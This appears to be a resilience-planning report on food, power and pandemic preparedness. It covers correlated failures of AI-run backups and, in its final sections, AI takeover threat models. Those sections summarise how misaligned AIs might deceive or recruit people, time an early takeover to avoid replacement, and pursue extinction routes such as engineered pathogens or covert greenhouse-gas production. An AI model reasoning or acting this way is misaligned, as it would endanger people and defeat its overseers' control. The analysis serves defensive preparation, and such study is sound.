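Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, has suggested preparing aquatic foods that need less capital than factories. They include duckweed, microalgae, seaweed, bivalves such as mussels, and fish from both the surface and depths of 200 to 600 metres. Denkenberger thinks these might withstand mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Scientists have urged researchers not to create mirror bacteria, because they might evade the defences of people, animals and plants.

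Duckweed is the weakest choice against an organism that harms plants in general, because it is a flowering plant. Seaweed and most microalgae are more distantly related to crops, so they might survive a disease that kills land plants. They would be less safe from a mirror organism that did not depend on a particular host. Farmers with enough fertiliser could grow microalgae in closed tubes to keep an infection out, but they could not isolate a seaweed farm in the open sea.

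Most food chains that support fish and bivalves begin with microscopic algae. If those algae died, surface fish and bivalves would soon run short of food. Deep-water fish might last longer by eating other animals and sinking remains, but they ultimately depend on the same algae. Bivalves also filter large volumes of water, which would expose them to whatever was in it.

Richards estimates that even in healthy seas, a year of extra American fishing would provide only about 30 days of food. Aquatic foods are most promising against diseases that affect only land plants. ALLFED's *Literature review resilient foods* already covers duckweed and simple microalgae farming, so research on them could help prepare for both nuclear winter and an attack on crops. Gas-fed bacteria grown in closed tanks would be safer against an organism that also spread through the sea, although operators would still have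 to keep contamination out.

### When essential workers stay at home

Denkenberger and colleagues describe how a severe pandemic could lead to a loss of power and then food:

1. Illness, death, quarantine and fear keep more and more workers at home.
2. Over several weeks, small blackouts accumulate because there are too few crews to repair storm damage.
3. Supply and demand for electricity fall out of balance, and power stations shut down to protect themselves. Too few staff are available to restart them.
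4. The failure spreads to phones, water, fuel and deliveries of spare parts, as it would after a long attack on the grid.
5. People in cities run out of food and water. Unrest and mass migration make it harder to organise a recovery.

Some of these failures would happen within a day, while others would take weeks or months. ALLFED also describes a feedback loop in which people without water or electricity find it harder to wash and stay at home, so infections rise and more workers fall ill. If the power stayed off, farmers would face the losses already described for a long blackout.

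The scenario is hypothetical, and COVID-19 was far less severe. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025), in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, report a 1.9% shortage of farm and food labour in the United States and a 2.6% fall in agricultural production in 2020. Meat processing fell by as much as 40% at one point, because people worked close together and had to shout over the noise. Staff shortages affected work at a third of US water utilities, but the country kept its water and power.

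A disease deadlier than COVID-19 could frighten far more people away from work. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, rice yields fell by 12% across Liberia and by up to 25% in the worst-hit districts, largely because farm workers feared infection. Yields fell this much even though far fewer people caught Ebola than COVID-19.

Dependence on small groups of specialists could be the most serious weakness. Mulhall and colleagues found that one infection in a power company's control room can send the whole shift into quarantine, so a company could run out of operators within weeks. Nuclear power stations need hundreds of specialised workers at close quarters to refuel every 18 to 24 months. Soldiers could fill some vacant jobs, as Denkenberger and colleagues suggest, but few could run a control room without training.

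Official plans assume a milder disease. FEMA, the US disaster agency, teaches that pandemic influenza could disrupt 40% of the workforce. The UK Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* uses a worst case in which half the population falls ill and 840,000 people die, or about 1 in 40 of those infected. By comparison, the H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed about half the people with confirmed infections, though it does not spread easily between people.

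Denkenberger and colleagues propose warning the public after the first small blackouts, so that people can store water and eat sparingly before a larger one. They also suggest moving people from cities to farms, where they would be nearer food and could help with the harvest. In a pandemic, moving people could spread the disease to the countryside, so governments would need to test or quarantine them before they travelled.

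### Seven million respirators for 27 million workers

Ordinary disposable masks might not protect indoor workers from a virus that spreads as easily as measles. Mulhall and colleagues therefore studied two stronger kinds of respirator: reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters, and hoods or masks with a fan that supplies filtered air. They estimated how many were available in the United States and how many the country would need during the first three months of an extreme pandemic. Each estimate is a range that, according to their model, has a 90% chance of containing the true number.

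| | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for all vital workers | 33 million | 16–65 million |
| Available quickly from every source counted | 7.1 million | 4.2–12 million |
| In national, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86–2.7 million |
| In national stockpiles alone | 440,000 | 210,000–670,000 |
| Needed to keep making more respirators | 270,000 | 110,000–660,000 |

The country has about 27 million vital workers, and some would need a replacement mask. Stockpiles would meet less than 5% of the total need. The biggest other source is private industry, where workers who handle dust, chemicals and similar hazards use about 4.8 million reusable masks. Governments could have almost five times as many masks if they arranged to collect them from these firms, manufacturers and shops, but most vital workers would still not have one.

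Many of the inputs are rough, because the researchers relied on old hospital surveys, market reports and their own judgement about how many jobs are vital. Even so, the highest estimate of supply is below the lowest estimate of need, so the shortage is a fairly safe conclusion. National stockpiles could probably equip the workers who make more respirators, so they are an obvious priority.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes at least one reusable respirator for every critical employee. Mulhall and colleagues assume reusable masks cost $25 to $50 each. At that price, the United States could buy the roughly 26 million it lacks for about $650 million to $1.3 billion, plus the cost of goggles, protective clothing, spare filters and fitting. That is far less than the estimated cost of hardening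 the US grid. Britain's new pandemic strategy also includes protective equipment for key workers, according to the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*.

ALLFED reports that, in early models, contingency plans are at least as cost-effective as stockpiling. Plans cost little. During COVID-19, some crews lived at water plants and grid control centres for a month while replacement crews quarantined at home. Such arrangements need decent pay and housing, since crowded accommodation spread the disease among migrant farm workers. Mulhall and colleagues also recommend banning utility disconnections. As a last resort, they suggest wood gas, draught animals and shortwave radio, which are also preparations for a blackout.

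### Clean air takes longer than a pandemic allows

Filtering the air protects everyone in a room, including people whose masks fit badly. *Emergency Deployment of In-Room Air Filtration Systems for Pandemic Resilience* (Ng, Scott and colleagues, 2025) examined how quickly countries could equip critical workplaces with filters during a pandemic. Its main design was the Corsi-Rosenthal box, a household fan attached to a cube of air filters, but it also considered reusing the large filters that remove dust at coal plants. The target was ten times as much clean air as COVID-era guidance recommended.

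Worldwide filter coverage would take about five years. North America, northern Europe and eastern Europe could get close to full coverage within about a year, but most other regions would take much longer. Factory output is the main limit, even if people reuse as many existing filters as possible. Control rooms that could lose their operators within weeks would therefore need filters installed beforehand, or priority for whatever was available. Few people work in these rooms, so equipping them early would use only a small share of the supply.

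Ng and colleagues recommend research into ultraviolet light and glycol vapours, which could disinfect air with fewer filters. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that widespread ventilation, filtration and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of a measles-like disease by 68%. An infected person who would otherwise infect 15 others would still infect about 5. Clean air would slow such a pandemic and make masks more effective, but it would not stop it on its own.

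### The value of a few months' warning

For a biological attack, disease surveillance could be worth more than a large grain reserve. Plans for nuclear winter do not include a detection system, and nobody would need one to learn that a nuclear war had happened. In Richards's example, officials detect a threat to plants in September, but farmers still harvest their maize and soya. If rationing begins at once, the country has about 100 months of stored crops by December, compared with about 70 if the warning comes only then. Without those harvests, it would have less than two years of food.

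Early detection of a human disease would give governments time to distribute masks and move crews into protected housing before many workers were infected. Mulhall and colleagues support monitoring for any unusual pathogen, since a test for known diseases could miss an engineered one.

A warning is useful only if governments act while the evidence is incomplete. In Richards' example, officials would have to stop ethanol production, exports and most animal feeding while the fields still looked healthy. A false alarm would be very expensive, so governments should decide beforehand what evidence would justify each step. They could start testing suspect fields and counting grain stocks at the first credible report, and wait for confirmation before slaughtering livestock on a large scale.

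## When AI runs the backup systems

A pandemic that kept engineers and dispatchers at home would give governments a strong reason to hand more of their work to AI, which can forecast electricity demand, plan food deliveries and answer phones. But a backup that relies on AI could fail together with the system it is supposed to replace if both use the same model, cloud service, supplier or update. An ordinary software bug is enough to cause such a common-mode failure, even without a hacker or an AI with aims of its own.

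### Advice and automatic control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight US and foreign partner agencies, describes AI models that monitor industrial equipment for early signs of a fault and alert an operator. Some controllers also run small models themselves to balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Companies mostly use large language models, the kind behind chatbots, in their offices, on data copied from the industrial network. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work.

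Grid operators use AI mainly for advice. Britain's operator uses machine learning to forecast solar output, and California's announced a trial in 2025 of generative AI to analyse reports of equipment outages. Williams and Mezossy-Dona, in *Why we can’t just wait for AI to solve the energy transition*, think AI could greatly improve dispatch (deciding which power stations run and when), but argue that most grids have too few sensors and controls for it to do much more. Both work for a company that develops grid hardware, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but software can't operate a switch that only opens by hand.

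Supermarkets use machine learning to predict sales and reorder stock, and they often buy the software from the same few suppliers. When criminals hacked one of these suppliers, Blue Yonder, in November 2024, they disrupted warehouses at the British supermarket Morrisons and staff scheduling at Starbucks. Some American emergency call centres use AI voice assistants to answer their non-emergency lines.

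| Service | AI as adviser | AI acting by itself | If the AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid control room | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine | Rare | Operators use simpler forecasts and keep more power stations in reserve |
| Microgrid | Plans for using the battery | Charging and discharging | A basic local controller can keep the power on, less efficiently |
| Food distribution | Sales forecasts | Routine reordering | Staff order by hand, if they can see what is in stock |
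| Emergency calls | Transcripts, translation and prompts | Answering non-emergency lines | Callers wait longer |

(Practice varies between countries and companies.)

An operator can ignore bad advice, but an automatic system may act on a mistake before anyone notices. CISA therefore recommends limiting AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, and says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. But an AI that only gives advice can end up in control if people stop checking what it recommends. An operator who has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each.

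A service can also come to depend on AI even if the AI never makes a mistake. Suppose an emergency centre receives 100 calls an hour and each takes six minutes, so it needs at least ten people. If AI takes over 40 routine calls an hour, six people can handle the rest. If the AI then goes down, those six can answer only 60 calls an hour, so the queue grows by 40 callers every hour.

### How much a second system helps

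Nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s to estimate how often a system and its backup would fail together. Suppose each of two systems has a probability p of failing when needed, and a share β of those failures comes from a cause that disables both. Then:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers the shared cause. The squared term covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. If p is 1% and β is 10%:

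- Shared cause: 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%
- Coincidence: (0.90 × 0.01)² = 0.000081, or 0.0081%
- Both fail: about 0.108%

If two systems each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both will be down at once only 0.01% of the time. If one in ten of each system's failures has a cause that disables both, losing both is about 11 times as likely.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two systems both fail | Three systems all fail |
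|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 50% | 0.503% | 0.500% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

(Each system fails 1% of the time, and a common cause disables all of them.)

Adding a third system of the same kind barely helps once β reaches 10%. Replacing the second system with a different kind would help more. If that reduced β from 10% to 1%, the chance of losing both systems would fall from 0.108% to 0.020%.

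Failures can also cluster in ways the average doesn't show. If 1,000 towns each have two systems with β at 10%, about one town on average will be without both. If the common cause is local, such as a flood, neighbouring towns can send help. But if all 1,000 towns use the same cloud service, the common cause could leave every town without both systems on one day in a thousand. The average would be nearly the same, but no town would have a working system to share that day.

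Engineers have decades of failure records for pumps and valves, and they commonly put β between 1% and 10% for duplicated equipment. AI controllers have no comparable record. A β measured in ordinary years could also be much too low for a catastrophe. CISA warns that AI becomes less accurate when conditions differ from its training data. A nuclear war would bring dim sunlight, closed factories and unusual demand for heating, so grid forecasts based on the same normal years could all become less accurate at once.

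### An outage that spread to healthy servers

Microsoft's outage in November 2026 shows how automatic recovery can spread a fault. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) describes the sequence:

1. In July a bug entered the software on Microsoft's servers. It had no visible effect for months.
2. On the evening of 11 November, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, the company's chat service, to the servers that handle Outlook email. An unrelated problem had already reduced their capacity.
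3. The extra traffic triggered the bug, and servers began to run out of memory and fail.
4. Other automatic systems moved the traffic to servers that still seemed healthy. These had the same bug, so they failed too.
5. After about 15 hours, Microsoft realised it had a major problem. It needed another 15 to start installing a fix.

At the worst point of Microsoft's Outlook outage, more than 80% of the servers behind Outlook were unresponsive. Engineers tried removing recent updates, but the bug predated them. Each server that restarted failed again under the backlog of traffic. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, adds that a system meant to contain such failures did not work.

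During a global Outlook outage, users in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour, according to Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*. The Irish Times' *Microsoft outage exposes global reliance on core tech providers* (2026) lists banks, governments, county sheriffs and pharmacies among those affected. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, failed along with Outlook, so an office that planned to use Copilot during an email outage would have lost both.

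Most people fell back on phone calls and paper during the Microsoft outage, but at least one safety system had no such alternative. Okunytė (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* that the outage blocked chlorine alerts at a German theme-park hotel and that 15 guests were injured. A siren wired directly to the chlorine sensor would not have depended on Microsoft's services.

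A single faulty update can do similar damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent one to its customers' Windows computers without releasing it in stages. About 8.5 million computers crashed, including some at airlines, hospitals and American emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

Ordinary software caused both failures. They show what can happen when many organisations depend on the same product, whether or not it contains AI, but they are not evidence that AI is less reliable than other programs. AI services also fail. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists outages of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It also describes drone strikes in March that cut power to Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A microgrid controlled from a distant data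 centre could therefore fail in a war even if its own panels and batteries were undamaged.

Several other failures in 2026 involved automatic systems that made large changes quickly. In February a clean-up program at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses before engineers stopped it. w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026) reports that faulty maintenance software deleted important network routes at a Microsoft cloud site in July. A limit on how much a program can change without approval might have prevented both failures, and would be useful for AI too.

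These cases are the worst of the year, so they make shared services look less reliable than they normally are. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) found that the big cloud services became more available overall, while their worst outages got worse. That may be a good trade-off for email, but for a backup meant for rare disasters, the worst outages matter more than average availability.

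### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Buying a second AI model from another company would help only if the two models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

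In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the measure exaggerates the problem. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same outcomes.

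*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a broader objection. It reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Much of the unexpected agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. But when the comparison included only similar models, the method could not distinguish a hard question from a weakness that all the models shared. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, so the correction comes partly from the same research group.

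For a backup, whether two models fail together matters more than why they do. The reason still affects the remedy. A second model might correct a flaw in one company's training data, but a problem that is hard for all models needs a different method, such as a fixed rule or a person who checks directly.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show why adding more models may not solve the problem. They gave seven models 64 trading decisions and measured the part of each trade that the gap between the price and the asset's true value did not explain. If N models each have variance σ² in this part and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

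(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, one model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging even an unlimited number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010. More capable models behaved more alike. Sharing a provider made no clear difference. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' result, but seven models are too few to settle the question.

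Agreement among the models helped when they had good information. In simulated markets, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as AI traders replaced random ones. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which said the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than its displayed value. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Food planners could face the same problem if AI tools in several ministries used the same mistaken harvest report. In that case, sending people to count the grain would help more than buying another model.

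None of these tests involved a power grid or an emergency line. The closest work on food is *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026), which models how farms that use the same software would share its errors. It uses data from five Moroccan cereal-growing systems to find mixtures of models that spread the risk without losing too much accuracy. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against treating software like a field of identical crops and doubt some of the standard objections to using one algorithm everywhere. If one model is much better than the rest, replacing it with worse ones to add variety could do more harm than good. That argument is stronger for everyday decisions than for a backup, which has to work when the best model fails.

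### The cost of refusing AI

AI could save lives by shortening a blackout. A black start, which restarts a grid after a total shutdown, can fail if engineers misjudge how much power a reconnected district will draw. Demand is often higher than usual because refrigerators and heaters all start at once. A good AI forecast of demand would reduce the risk of failure, and engineers could use it without giving AI control of any switches. If the forecast shortened a five-day blackout to three and a half days, a hospital with 3.9 days of diesel would not run out. Its accuracy would be uncertain, though, because long blackouts are too rare to provide much training data.

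Fault detection is better supported by evidence, though much of the evidence comes from simpler software. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that equipment that automatically locates faults and reroutes power had cut the number of customers losing supply by up to 45%. Most such equipment follows fixed rules. CISA advises companies to check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI.

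Results in emergency call centres are less encouraging. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, software listened to calls and alerted dispatchers when it suspected a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93% of cases with the alerts and 91% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. AI may help more where dispatchers are less experienced or too few, as they would be in a pandemic.

Rationing is a good task for AI because a plan is harder to write than to check. Each day, software could recalculate which towns should receive grain and which water plants need diesel. A clerk could confirm that the deliveries do not exceed the stocks and that no town falls below its minimum. If officials printed the plan for the next 30 days, food could keep moving after the computers stopped.

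Engineers can use the beta-factor model to estimate when greater reliability is worth the extra dependence. Suppose two older backup systems each fail 2% of the time, and 1% of those failures have a shared cause that disables both (β = 1%). Both fail together about 0.059% of the time. AI halves each system's failure rate to 1%, but both systems now use the same model, and β rises to 10%. Single failures become about half as common, while the chance of losing both systems nearly doubles, to 0.108%. If engineers could keep β below about 5%, the AI systems would have fewer single failures and fewer joint failures than the older ones. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that utilities should put as much effort into separating AI systems as into improving them.

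### Keeping a way to work without it

| Remedy | Failure it protects against | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Practised manual operation | Loss of any AI or cloud service | Staff time; enough trained people |
| Different suppliers | A fault in one product | More training and spare parts; products may not work together |
| Offline controls | Loss of the internet or a data centre | Local equipment; slower updates |
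| Staged updates | A new fault reaching every site at once | Delayed security fixes; may miss dormant bugs |

Manual operation protects against the widest range of failures, but people lose skills they don't use. Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this in 2025 at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. CISA expects a similar loss of skill among industrial operators and recommends training them to check AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or what they can see and hear.

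Practising without AI is fairly cheap. If each of a water plant's 20 operators spent one eight-hour shift every three months running it without AI, that would total 640 hours a year, or about a third of one full-time job. Keeping enough staff is more expensive. The emergency centre with six people instead of ten would need a list of trained reserves, or an agreement with a neighbouring centre that uses a different system.

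Using different suppliers can create new problems if their products share a network. On 13 November 2026, a day after the Microsoft outage, nearly all departing flights in the United States stopped for about five hours. The Straits Times reported that the problem disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days (*L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*, 2026). L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, said two kinds of router were incompatible and had flooded the network with messages. HPE, which supplied some of the new equipment, replied that its device had worked exactly as configured (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026).

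According to Burke (2026), in *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*, engineers were replacing 20-year-old equipment and running the old and new routers side by side, so the mix was not a deliberately varied backup. The failure is therefore a reason to keep a backup from a different supplier on a separate network, not to avoid different suppliers. Buyers should also check what each supplier's product runs on, because two companies may rent the same cloud service or build on the same AI model.

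Offline controls avoid that hidden dependence. CISA tells companies to ask suppliers whether their products can run on site without a constant internet connection, and whether operators can turn the AI features off. It also recommends setting minimum performance limits in advance, so that a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control if the AI falls below them. A microgrid could use an online model to get the most from its battery and still have a simple local controller that keeps the power on, but that controller must be able to take over without a signal from the online model.

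Even the switch to a backup needs testing. In October 2026 an underground cable fault cut mains power to one of Google's London data centres. Haranas reports that badly configured control logic, which failed to check both the voltage and the position of a circuit breaker, contributed to a disruption of about six hours. Banks, courts and hospitals lost services.

Staged updates would have limited the CrowdStrike failure, because the first computers to receive the update would have crashed within minutes. They would not have prevented Microsoft's failure. The company does test changes in laboratories and on small parts of its network, but it concentrated on older, weaker machines, and the bug did more damage on newer ones. A backup would have escaped the bug only if its software had been about four months out of date. Leaving known security flaws open for that long would be dangerous on a computer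 connected to the internet, but it is much safer on an offline backup, which intruders can't easily reach.

CISA's guidance is voluntary, and small utilities may not have the money to follow all of it. They could begin by disconnecting one site from the internet for a day, with the normal crew ready to step in, and writing down everything that stops working.

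## Takeover by a misaligned AI

Engineers could fix Microsoft's outage because the bug that caused it didn't adapt to their repairs. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could plan around both repairs and backups. A takeover would occur if such an AI deliberately gained lasting power over humanity. No AI system has attempted this, but people other than specialists now worry about it too. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI researchers, including some at Anthropic, publicly acknowledged in September that AI might kill all humans within a decade.

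Stored food and generators would probably not matter in a fast and complete takeover, but they are much more likely to matter if an attempt fails or if the AI still needs people. Many people who take the danger of a takeover seriously think such supplies have nothing to do with it.

### Why food and generators might make no difference

The argument has four steps:

1. The AI is far more capable than everyone who opposes it.
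2. It seeks lasting control, or pursues some other goal without regard for people.
3. It can find any survivors and kill them, or destroy what they live on.
4. Stores of food, fuel and radios change none of this.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that an AI would not even need to be cleverer than people. He asks readers to suppose that many systems with roughly human abilities cooperate against humanity. Creating such a system takes far more computing than running it. In his example, training takes 10³⁰ operations, and one copy working at a human level uses 10¹⁴ operations a second:

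10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computers that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers. People could still switch off servers, but Karnofsky expects the AIs to recruit, deceive or threaten people, who would then rent buildings and machines in their own names. From such a "headquarters", the AIs could develop weapons and break into other systems.

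Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, covers the later steps. He considers refuges, which are stocked shelters whose occupants would help to rebuild civilisation. Building one is a bet on three conditions:

- A global catastrophe happens.
- The people in the refuge survive it.
- They can then help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so alone.

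Beckstead classes runaway AI and alien invasion as "overkill" disasters because either one "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors", including those in a refuge.

Beckstead judges refuges by whether they could determine the fate of civilisation. A grain reserve has to meet a lower standard, because it is worth having if it saves anyone who would otherwise starve. His paper also has only a few lines on AI and does not cover attempted AI takeovers that fail.

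An AI could also disempower people while feeding them well, in which case extra food would not help them regain control.

### An AI that can't afford to wait

Denkenberger argues that an AI would not necessarily win. A system that expects its developers to deactivate it within a year might try to take over early, even if its chance of success is low.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an AI cares only about taking over. It has a 10% chance of succeeding if it acts now, and would have a 90% chance if it survived for several more years. But its developers will probably replace it before then, so it has only a 5% chance of surviving that long.

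- Act now: 10%
- Wait: 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%

The AI does better by acting now, even though it would have a 90% chance of failing and leaving people with the damage. If better-protected infrastructure cut its chance of succeeding now to 4%, it would do better to wait. The chance of a takeover would then fall from 10% to 4.5%, and people would avoid the damage from a failed attempt. Developers would need to use the extra time well, because every later model might face the same choice.

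Karnofsky, by contrast, expects misaligned AIs to wait until they can win, like rebels who avoid hopeless attacks. Meanwhile, companies would put more and more copies to work. An AI would also have less reason to hurry if it expected its successors to share its goals. Nobody knows which kind of system developers are more likely to build, but preparation is worth more if Denkenberger is right.

How far an AI could get ahead of humans also depends on whether human defences improve. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, AI has wiped out humanity by 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario's AI gains enormous powers while human defences barely change. He would expect people by then to have devices that make and inject medicines against new infections.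 A commenter in the online discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* replies that AIs would be designing those defences and, if the best AIs were allied, could fail to produce the crucial ones or make poor versions.

That reply does not apply to grain silos or hand pumps, which people designed long before AI and can check themselves. It does apply to a modern food factory if an AI wrote its control software. Old equipment is worth keeping for this reason, though it cannot protect people from a virus.

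### Would a takeover kill people?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

Greenblatt thinks an AI with complete power and no reason to keep people alive would eventually kill everyone, probably as a side effect of building ever more industry. But sparing people might delay that expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival could be enough to keep people alive. He puts the chance that such a preference exists and is sufficient at about 70%.

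| Cause of death | Chance of extinction from this cause | Could stored food and backup power help? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's industry takes over land or ruins the environment | 15% | Only where people can still live |
| The AI sets out to kill people or do something equivalent | 4% | Very little |
| The takeover itself, or failed attempts before it | 5% | Yes, against hunger and cold, but not against weapons |

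(The percentages are Greenblatt's guesses and assume that a takeover happens. The last column applies them to the preparations.)

In the outcomes without extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. With 8.2 billion people alive, that gives:

0.75 × 0.35 × 8.2 billion ≈ 2.2 billion deaths

If food and power prevented a tenth of those deaths, they would save more than 200 million people on average. The survivors would still live under the AI's control, so these preparations could save many lives without making the long-term future any freer. By contrast, Beckstead describes refuges as expensive for each life saved but possibly cheap for each future generation that gets to exist.

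Greenblatt also expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to secure a takeover with so many opponents alive. Food and backup power would help most against these weaker AIs.

Others are more pessimistic about an AI's willingness to spare people. A reader of the notes put the chance that it would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, and another forecast put average deaths after a takeover at 89%. A commenter in the discussion *But why would the AI kill us?* considers billions of deaths reasonably likely, with a chance nearer to 50% than 99%. These are all guesses about the motives of systems that do not exist yet, and they vary too much to justify either ignoring the possibility of survivors or counting on it.

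### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report published in May 2025, examines whether an AI that was trying to exterminate humanity could succeed. The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

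The team found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less soot than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not contaminate all usable farmland. Some people would survive, and the nuclear-winter foods would increase their number.

Pathogens looked more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might eventually rebuild the population. But the researchers thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal. The AI's main difficulty would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Food reserves matter because a community can stay isolated only as long as it can feed itself. A city with three days of food would have to let lorries in long before a village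 with its own well and a year of grain had to accept visitors.

Deliberate heating of the planet was the clearest threat. A few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases, less than the weight of plastic made each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The gases would last for hundreds or thousands of years, longer than any food reserve. Moving cold-tolerant crops to the tropics would be the wrong response to heating. An AI would have to make all this gas without inspectors noticing, so monitoring chemical plants would be a much better defence than storing food.

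RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- The objective of killing everyone.
- Control of the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing.
- The ability to keep operating without human maintenance workers.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's prediction that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". It also quotes a warning that an AI could combine methods, for example by firing nuclear weapons at groups that had survived a pandemic. The pandemic would then not have to kill nearly everyone.

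The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of such dangers, replied that RAND had studied the wrong threshold. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a country they want to rule. The Observatory's example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population, before the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in this way could then cause extinction over any length of time, if that were its goal. The Observatory also saw no reason why a more intelligent system would use only the methods RAND had examined.

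The Observatory is right that control is the lower threshold, and it matters more for judging preparation. But the Rotterdam example makes conquest look too easy. German troops were already fighting inside the country, and the occupation that followed relied on soldiers, Dutch officials and railway workers. An AI would need people or machines to do the same jobs, so RAND's finding about maintenance workers still matters even if the AI isn't trying to kill anyone.

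### Five ways it could go

| Outcome | Food | Backup power | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and complete takeover | Almost no benefit | Almost no benefit | Almost no benefit |
| Failed attempt that wrecks infrastructure | Large benefit | Large benefit if offline | Large benefit |
| Threats to cut off food or power | Large benefit if stores are scattered | Large benefit if offline | Help people refuse together |
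| Slow capture of institutions | Almost no benefit | Little benefit; manual skills matter more | Some benefit if independent |
| Indifference that leaves survivors | Some benefit where people can still farm | Some benefit at village scale | Some benefit |

A fast and complete takeover would deprive people of control over the machines, and nothing in plans for nuclear winter would restore it. Grain stores and food factories might survive the first day, but the AI could find them through company records and satellite images, then seize or destroy them. Hidden food would only delay people's deaths if the AI aimed to kill them, and an AI that aimed to keep them alive could supply the food itself. A reserve might still feed people for a few chaotic weeks before either outcome, but that benefit is small compared with its intended use in a famine.

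### A failed attempt that leaves wreckage

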